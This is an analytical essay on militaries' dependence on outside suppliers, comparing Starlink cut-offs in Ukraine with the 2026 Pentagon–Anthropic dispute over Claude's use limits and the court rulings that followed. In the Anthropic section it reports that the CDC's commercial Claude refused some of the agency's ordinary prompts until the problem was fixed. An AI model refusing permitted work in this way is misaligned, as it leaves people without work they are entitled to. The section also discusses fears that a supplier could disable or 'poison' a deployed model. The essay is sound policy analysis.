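| Crimea, 2022 | Musk | Fear of escalation | Coverage never existed | Sea drones could not attack | None reported |
| Kherson, 2022 | Musk, according to three anonymous sources | Probably fear of nuclear war | None | Hours or days of blackout | Radio |
| Drone limits, 2023 | SpaceX | Not meant for offensive use | Announced afterwards | Unclear | Starshield, later |
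| Satellite images, March 2025 | US government | Pause in support | None known | About a week without the portal | Non-American satellites |
| Global outage, July 2025 | Nobody | Software fault | None | About 2.5 hours offline at the front | Radio |
| Microsoft, September 2025 | Microsoft | Ban on mass surveillance | About seven weeks of public warning | One Israeli unit lost some services | Amazon's cloud, reportedly |
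| Terminal register, February 2026 | Ukraine and SpaceX | Russian attack drones | A few days | Russian units lost Starlink | Radio and cable |
| Speed cap, October 2026 | Disputed | Disputed | None | 71% fewer recorded hits on the first day | No full substitute |
| Speed cap, November 2026 | Unknown | Technical, according to SpaceX | None | Missed interceptions | No full substitute |

A military can lose access to a service through an owner's decision, the terms of service, a technical failure or pressure from the supplier's home government, and these call for different precautions. A contract with a notice period and penalties might restrain an owner. A customer can read the terms of service before signing and negotiate over them, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic. Only a second system helps against a software fault. Government pressure is the hardest to guard against, because a company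 may have to obey its government whatever it has promised a foreign army, and a second supplier from the same country may have to obey too.

The categories are harder to tell apart when a company enforces its terms selectively, because it then has nearly as much discretion as it would with no rule. Microsoft cited a published rule, reviewed the facts and cut off specific services. SpaceX, by contrast, announced a rule against offensive use in 2023, left Ukraine's attack drones connected for most of the next three years, and then invoked the rule during a political dispute.

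### Whether Ukraine would have been better off without Starlink

One counterargument is that Ukraine would have been far worse off without Starlink. Vadym Prystaiko, Ukraine's ambassador to Britain until 2023, told Reuters that thanks to the service "the whole state was preserved", since the government kept its data in the cloud and reached it through Starlink. SpaceX delivered within days, when ordinary procurement would have taken months. The Kherson offensive also ended in a Ukrainian victory, despite the Starlink blackout during it.

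I find this reply convincing as far as it goes.

It settles whether Ukraine should have accepted Starlink in 2022, when nobody offered anything comparable, but not whether Ukraine should have kept building its drone operations around a single network for the next four years. In 2023 the deputy battalion commander could imagine coping without Starlink, but Ukraine was not yet using it to steer drones at moving vehicles far behind the front.

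News coverage also exaggerates how often the service fails, because reporters rarely cover days when Starlink works normally. The October cap lasted ten days out of about 1,700 since the first terminals arrived, or 0.6%. But military secrecy hides some failures, and the Kherson order didn't become public for almost three years. The timing of failures matters more here than their frequency, since the Kherson blackout came during an offensive and the October cap during a quarrel with Washington.

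Musk wrote in March 2025 that Ukraine's "entire front line would collapse" if he turned Starlink off. Nobody has tested this. Russia's experience in February 2026 suggests that losing Starlink would make operations slower and clumsier rather than cause a collapse, though Russia had never relied on it as heavily as Ukraine does.

### The search for alternatives

The only large European alternative to Starlink is OneWeb, which belongs to the French company Eutelsat. It has more than 600 satellites, compared with more than 11,000 for SpaceX. *How Ukraine is using SpaceX to escape Elon Musk* (Averre, 2026) reports that OneWeb's terminals cost as much as $10,000 and that even the backpack version introduced in February 2026 weighs about nine kilograms. A standard Starlink terminal costs a few hundred dollars. Starlink terminals can't connect to OneWeb, so Ukraine would have to replace them, as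 a satellite consultant explained in *Can Europe step in as Ukraine struggles with Starlink* (The Straits Times, 2026). By one estimate, Ukraine's forces had up to 100,000 terminals in early 2025. Replacing that many at OneWeb's top price would cost $1 billion before subscription fees, and OneWeb might not have the capacity to serve them.

Eutelsat's chief executive argues that his company is safer because its board, rather than he alone, would decide whether to cut off a country. Board control would help protect customers from an impulsive owner, but not from a software fault.

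Other networks are years away. The European Union plans 348 satellites under a programme called IRIS², with the first launches in 2029. The Finnish companies ICEYE and Nokia agreed with Ukraine's defence ministry in October 2026 to explore a separate network and expect their first satellites in 2028. Canada has put CA$2.3 billion into a contract for Telesat's Lightspeed network. *Telesat Lightspeed could give Ukraine a Starlink backup* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) presents that network as a possible reserve for Ukraine. Ukraine's own first communications satellite, OBRIA NANO, reached orbit on 1 October 2026 aboard a SpaceX rocket. Eutelsat is also preparing to launch its next 32 satellites with SpaceX, so Europe's effort to reduce its dependence on Starlink currently relies on SpaceX launches.

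Poland pays for several military and commercial systems at once. Its foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, said that in wartime "you want duplicated systems", even though they cost more. Kuragina likewise thinks Ukraine's most realistic option is to combine several communication channels with more autonomous drones. A speed cap does not affect a drone that can find its target without a satellite link, but the drone's operator may be unable to supervise the attack. Most of the engineers in RAND's survey were uncomfortable with that.

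## Contracts, court rulings and the Pentagon's attempt to replace Anthropic

Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its AI model, Claude, for two purposes, attacks without human supervision and mass surveillance of Americans. The public evidence on this dispute is better than on any of the Starlink episodes, because both sides had to explain themselves in court.

### From a contract to a national security finding

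American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The agencies' terms of use were looser than the public's, permitting offensive cyber operations, for example, but they always ruled out the two uses. The Pentagon nevertheless gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

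That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its use restrictions and accept "any lawful use" terms, which let the government use a product for anything the law permits. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon AI contract.

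On 24 February Hegseth gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, three days to agree. Otherwise, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which would bar it from certain defence work on the grounds that it endangered national security. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. These threats seem contradictory, since the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to buy and the second that it is essential.

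Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation, which he signed on 3 March. Hegseth also declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed this wider ban. The government feared sabotage, but its lawyers also told the court that one of the designations would not stop contractors from using Claude as a general tool to write software for national security systems, as the law firm Wiley reported in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

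### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's case rests on democratic control. Voters can remove a president and Congress can cut a programme's funding, but neither can dismiss Anthropic's chief executive. Commanders also need to know in advance what they may do with their software. Emil Michael, the undersecretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. That would be unworkable during a missile attack. Anthropic may also add to its two limits. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that the government's lawyer warned appeals judges of a "very real prospect of new red lines".

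Anthropic could reply that it knows its product's weaknesses. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. An engine maker can refuse to certify an engine above a certain altitude without claiming command of the air force. The comparison works less well for surveillance, where Anthropic's objection was partly moral and political. It argued that "AI fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance on Americans" and that existing law had not caught up. But Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

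"Any lawful use" terms leave open who decides what is lawful. In a classified programme, the Pentagon's own lawyers usually decide first, and the public may never learn what they decided. The terms therefore transfer control to the executive branch, not to the elected government as a whole.

The two positions are compatible if the military can buy elsewhere, because Anthropic can then refuse and the Pentagon can choose a supplier that doesn't. A refusal becomes something like a veto only when the Pentagon can't replace Claude in time, so much of the argument about principle depends on how heavily the Pentagon relied on Claude.

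### Whether a supplier can switch off a model on a classified network

In March 2026 Michael warned in a memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, described in a court declaration how the arrangement works:

1. Anthropic trains a model and hands it to the Pentagon or a contractor.
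2. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test it, partly with prompts that imitate real tasks, and decide whether to approve it.
3. Once installed, the model stays as it is. Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut it down, and cannot see what users ask it.
4. To update the model, Anthropic trains a new one, which goes through the same tests before it replaces the old one.

The government did not dispute this. Michael warned of a mid-operation shutdown in a declaration of 17 March but not in his next one, a week later. The description comes from Anthropic, but the Pentagon runs the networks and had strong reason to contradict it.

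Anthropic therefore could not enforce its own restrictions, or even notice if the military broke them. Amodei told Bloomberg he did not know whether the military had used Claude in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026).

A supplier therefore has much less power over a model installed on a classified network than over one it runs on its own computers. But even if the supplier doesn't change the model, it can still refuse a task because of its training. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. This is probably the episode Pirate Wires described as an update crippling the agency's systems. The California court found no sign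 that the agency suspected malice or even negligence.

The government's remaining argument was that Anthropic might "poison" a future version of its model. The California court answered that the Pentagon decides whether to install new versions. The appeals court in Washington replied that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Both points have merit. An army can fight a campaign of several weeks with the model it has, but after a year or two that model will be far behind those of rival armies.

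### Two rulings under two laws

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two statutes, which different courts review.

| | California district court, 27 August 2026 | Appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit), 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Also "manipulating" a product so as to deny its function |
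| Bad motive | Needed | Not needed, according to the majority |
| Why the Pentagon acted | Largely to punish public criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Anthropic won | The Pentagon won, 2–1 |

According to Lawfare, Congress passed the older law in 2011 after a foreign intelligence service used a USB drive to get malware into classified networks. The California court held that the law covers covert acts, not open disputes over contract terms. It also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps. The undersecretary for intelligence should have provided the risk assessment, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, provided it instead, and nobody explained why a milder measure would not be enough. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael wrote to Anthropic that a deal was "very close". The court said the Pentagon could still buy AI from any supplier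 it chose.

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the appeals court that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour every time it trains a version. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Katsas mentioned the "deeply sobering prospect" that models with too many constraints might shut down and make operations fail.

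The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the older law, so the legal conclusions can both stand. The courts' accounts of the Pentagon's motive are harder to reconcile. The California court's account seems right for the sweeping bans of 27 February, which Trump and Hegseth announced with insults and which went far beyond military systems. The appeals court's account is more plausible for the narrower exclusion, since the Pentagon might well have dropped even a supplier that refused the same term quietly.

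Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson warned in her dissent that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. The majority's reading could apply to any AI developer that insists on a restriction, because all of them shape their models through training. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in the case, objected to this uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

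The appeals ruling leaves Anthropic excluded for now. On 13 October the company asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case, but bases this on only three major cases since 2018 in which that court reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

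### Replacing Claude as a test of lock-in

In early March 2026 the Pentagon's chief information officer told all parts of the department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, or by about 1 September. Civilian agencies moved much faster. The government's personnel office blocked Claude on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury removed it within a week. The health department told its staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives" only after the order. These agencies may have depended little on Claude, or they may have complied without assessing what they would lose.

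The Wall Street Journal reported in March, according to The Intercept, that US Central Command had used Claude in the bombing of Iran after the ban, including for "target identification". Michael later said that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and that connecting a model to classified systems takes a lot of work, "so it wasn't like I could just turn on a few other models" (Defense One's *Pentagon will 'never again' rely on a single AI provider, official says*). He had an interest in making Anthropic's position look dangerous, but the admission also reflected badly on his own department.

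The Pentagon signed contracts with other suppliers quickly. OpenAI reportedly completed its deal for classified networks on 27 February, the day of the ban, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the deal "definitely rushed". DW reported that the Pentagon signed agreements in May with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, SpaceX and Reflection, a start-up that makes open models. Oracle soon joined them. Getting the software to users took longer. Users of the unclassified GenAI.mil, for example, waited half a year for ChatGPT.

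The test is imperfect because the California court suspended the February bans and one of the designations on 26 March. The other designation stayed in force, and the Pentagon remained free to change suppliers. On 27 August, five days before the deadline, the court still referred to the version of Claude "currently in use". The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse writes that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, but government lawyers argued in the California case that nobody had yet terminated the company's federal contracts.

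Some agencies also wanted more from Anthropic. News outlets reported in the spring that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was starting to use Mythos, Anthropic's new model for finding security flaws.

The Pentagon seems to have depended on Claude in the strict sense for some classified work in the spring of 2026, because it could not switch within the time the Iran campaign allowed. The lock-in appears to last months rather than years, which is long enough to matter in a war, though Anthropic never tried to withdraw Claude during one.

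### What the other firms agreed to

Michael said the eight firms had promised to let the Pentagon use their tools "for all lawful use cases". The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* reports that the official announcement used the phrase "lawful operational use" and presumes, without confirmation, that the other firms accepted the same terms as OpenAI. One unnamed company said its agreement requires human oversight in certain situations (Emirates 24/7's *Pentagon inks AI deals with Google, Microsoft, AWS, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX*).

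The Intercept sued to see the contracts and received more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. They begin with the July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The companies could receive briefings on military missions and threats. In return, they would advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy and take part in simulated crises. They would also forecast the risks of their own future models, so the Pentagon was partly relying on its suppliers to judge how risky their products were. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, calls this forecasting role a conflict of interest.

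OpenAI's amendment of 27 February lets the company place engineers with combat commands. The government completely blacked out the amendment's "System Oversight" section. OpenAI says its signed agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions.

If so, OpenAI obtained limits at least as broad as those that led the Pentagon to exclude Anthropic. Perhaps OpenAI's limits only restate existing law and add nothing to "any lawful use". Or perhaps the Pentagon objected more to Anthropic's public criticism than to its restrictions, as the California court concluded. Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in OpenAI's deal were "safety theater", but he was a competitor who had just lost the business. The blacked-out section might show which explanation is right.

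The Intercept found no oversight section in the Google and xAI papers. The government has not yet released those firms' contracts for classified networks, so the missing section is weak evidence of what they accepted. In two other documents, the Pentagon asks OpenAI to reduce how often its models refuse military requests. OpenAI and the Pentagon said these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract has no such provision.

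This secrecy supports the worry that a military can remove a firm's restrictions without public oversight. Anthropic's restrictions became a public issue because the company argued about them openly, whereas a company that quietly gave up the same restrictions might attract no attention.

### Three remedies and what they cost

The Pentagon has chosen to reduce its dependence on any one AI company by using several. Defense One reported that an Oracle executive, whose company gains from this approach, told the news site Nextgov/FCW that officials want to replace Anthropic "with four model providers". Using several suppliers protects against one company's refusal, but less well against problems the companies have in common.

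An example with assumed numbers shows how much sharing matters. Suppose three suppliers each have a 5% chance of failing in a given year, independently of one another. The chance that all three fail is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or 0.0125%. Now suppose that all three models run on one cloud, which has a 2% chance of failing. The military loses everything if the cloud fails, or if the cloud holds and all three suppliers fail:

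0.02 + 0.98 × 0.000125 ≈ 0.0201, or about 2%

That is about 160 times the risk without the shared cloud. A fourth supplier on the same cloud would barely change the risk, but a second, independent cloud that can run all three models would cut it to about 0.05%.

The Pentagon has contracts with four large cloud companies, so it could build something like this. But each combination of model and cloud needs its own security approval, testing and integration, the same work that made Claude hard to replace. Several suppliers may also carry the same risk. An allied government that buys from three American companies still depends on decisions in Washington, as Ukraine does with Starlink. If the appeals ruling discourages companies from bidding, the Pentagon could have fewer alternatives because of how it treated one supplier.

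A developer can't withdraw an open-weight model that a military has already downloaded, but the military must provide the computers, security and engineers that a supplier would otherwise bring. Anthropic couldn't alter or shut off Claude on classified networks either, so the main gain from an open-weight model is the freedom to modify it and to keep using it without a new contract. Someone still has to train the next version. A military that can retrain a model can also remove any limits the developer built in, which makes the worry about oversight worse.

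If the government owns its data in a form that other systems can read, it can change suppliers without starting again. If it employs people who can test models, as SIPRI's researchers advise, it doesn't have to trust a supplier's account of them. The Pentagon already tests each version of Claude before using it. But according to the Brennan Center, it has sharply cut its wider efforts to test major weapons systems and assess the risk of civilian harm.

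Rebuilding this capacity would take years, and the government would compete with AI companies for the same people. The government would also have to pay to train a model if it wanted a substitute for Claude or Gemini. More in-house expertise would help the Pentagon check its suppliers, but Congress and the public could oversee the Pentagon's use of those suppliers only if someone outside the department had the right to read the unredacted contracts.
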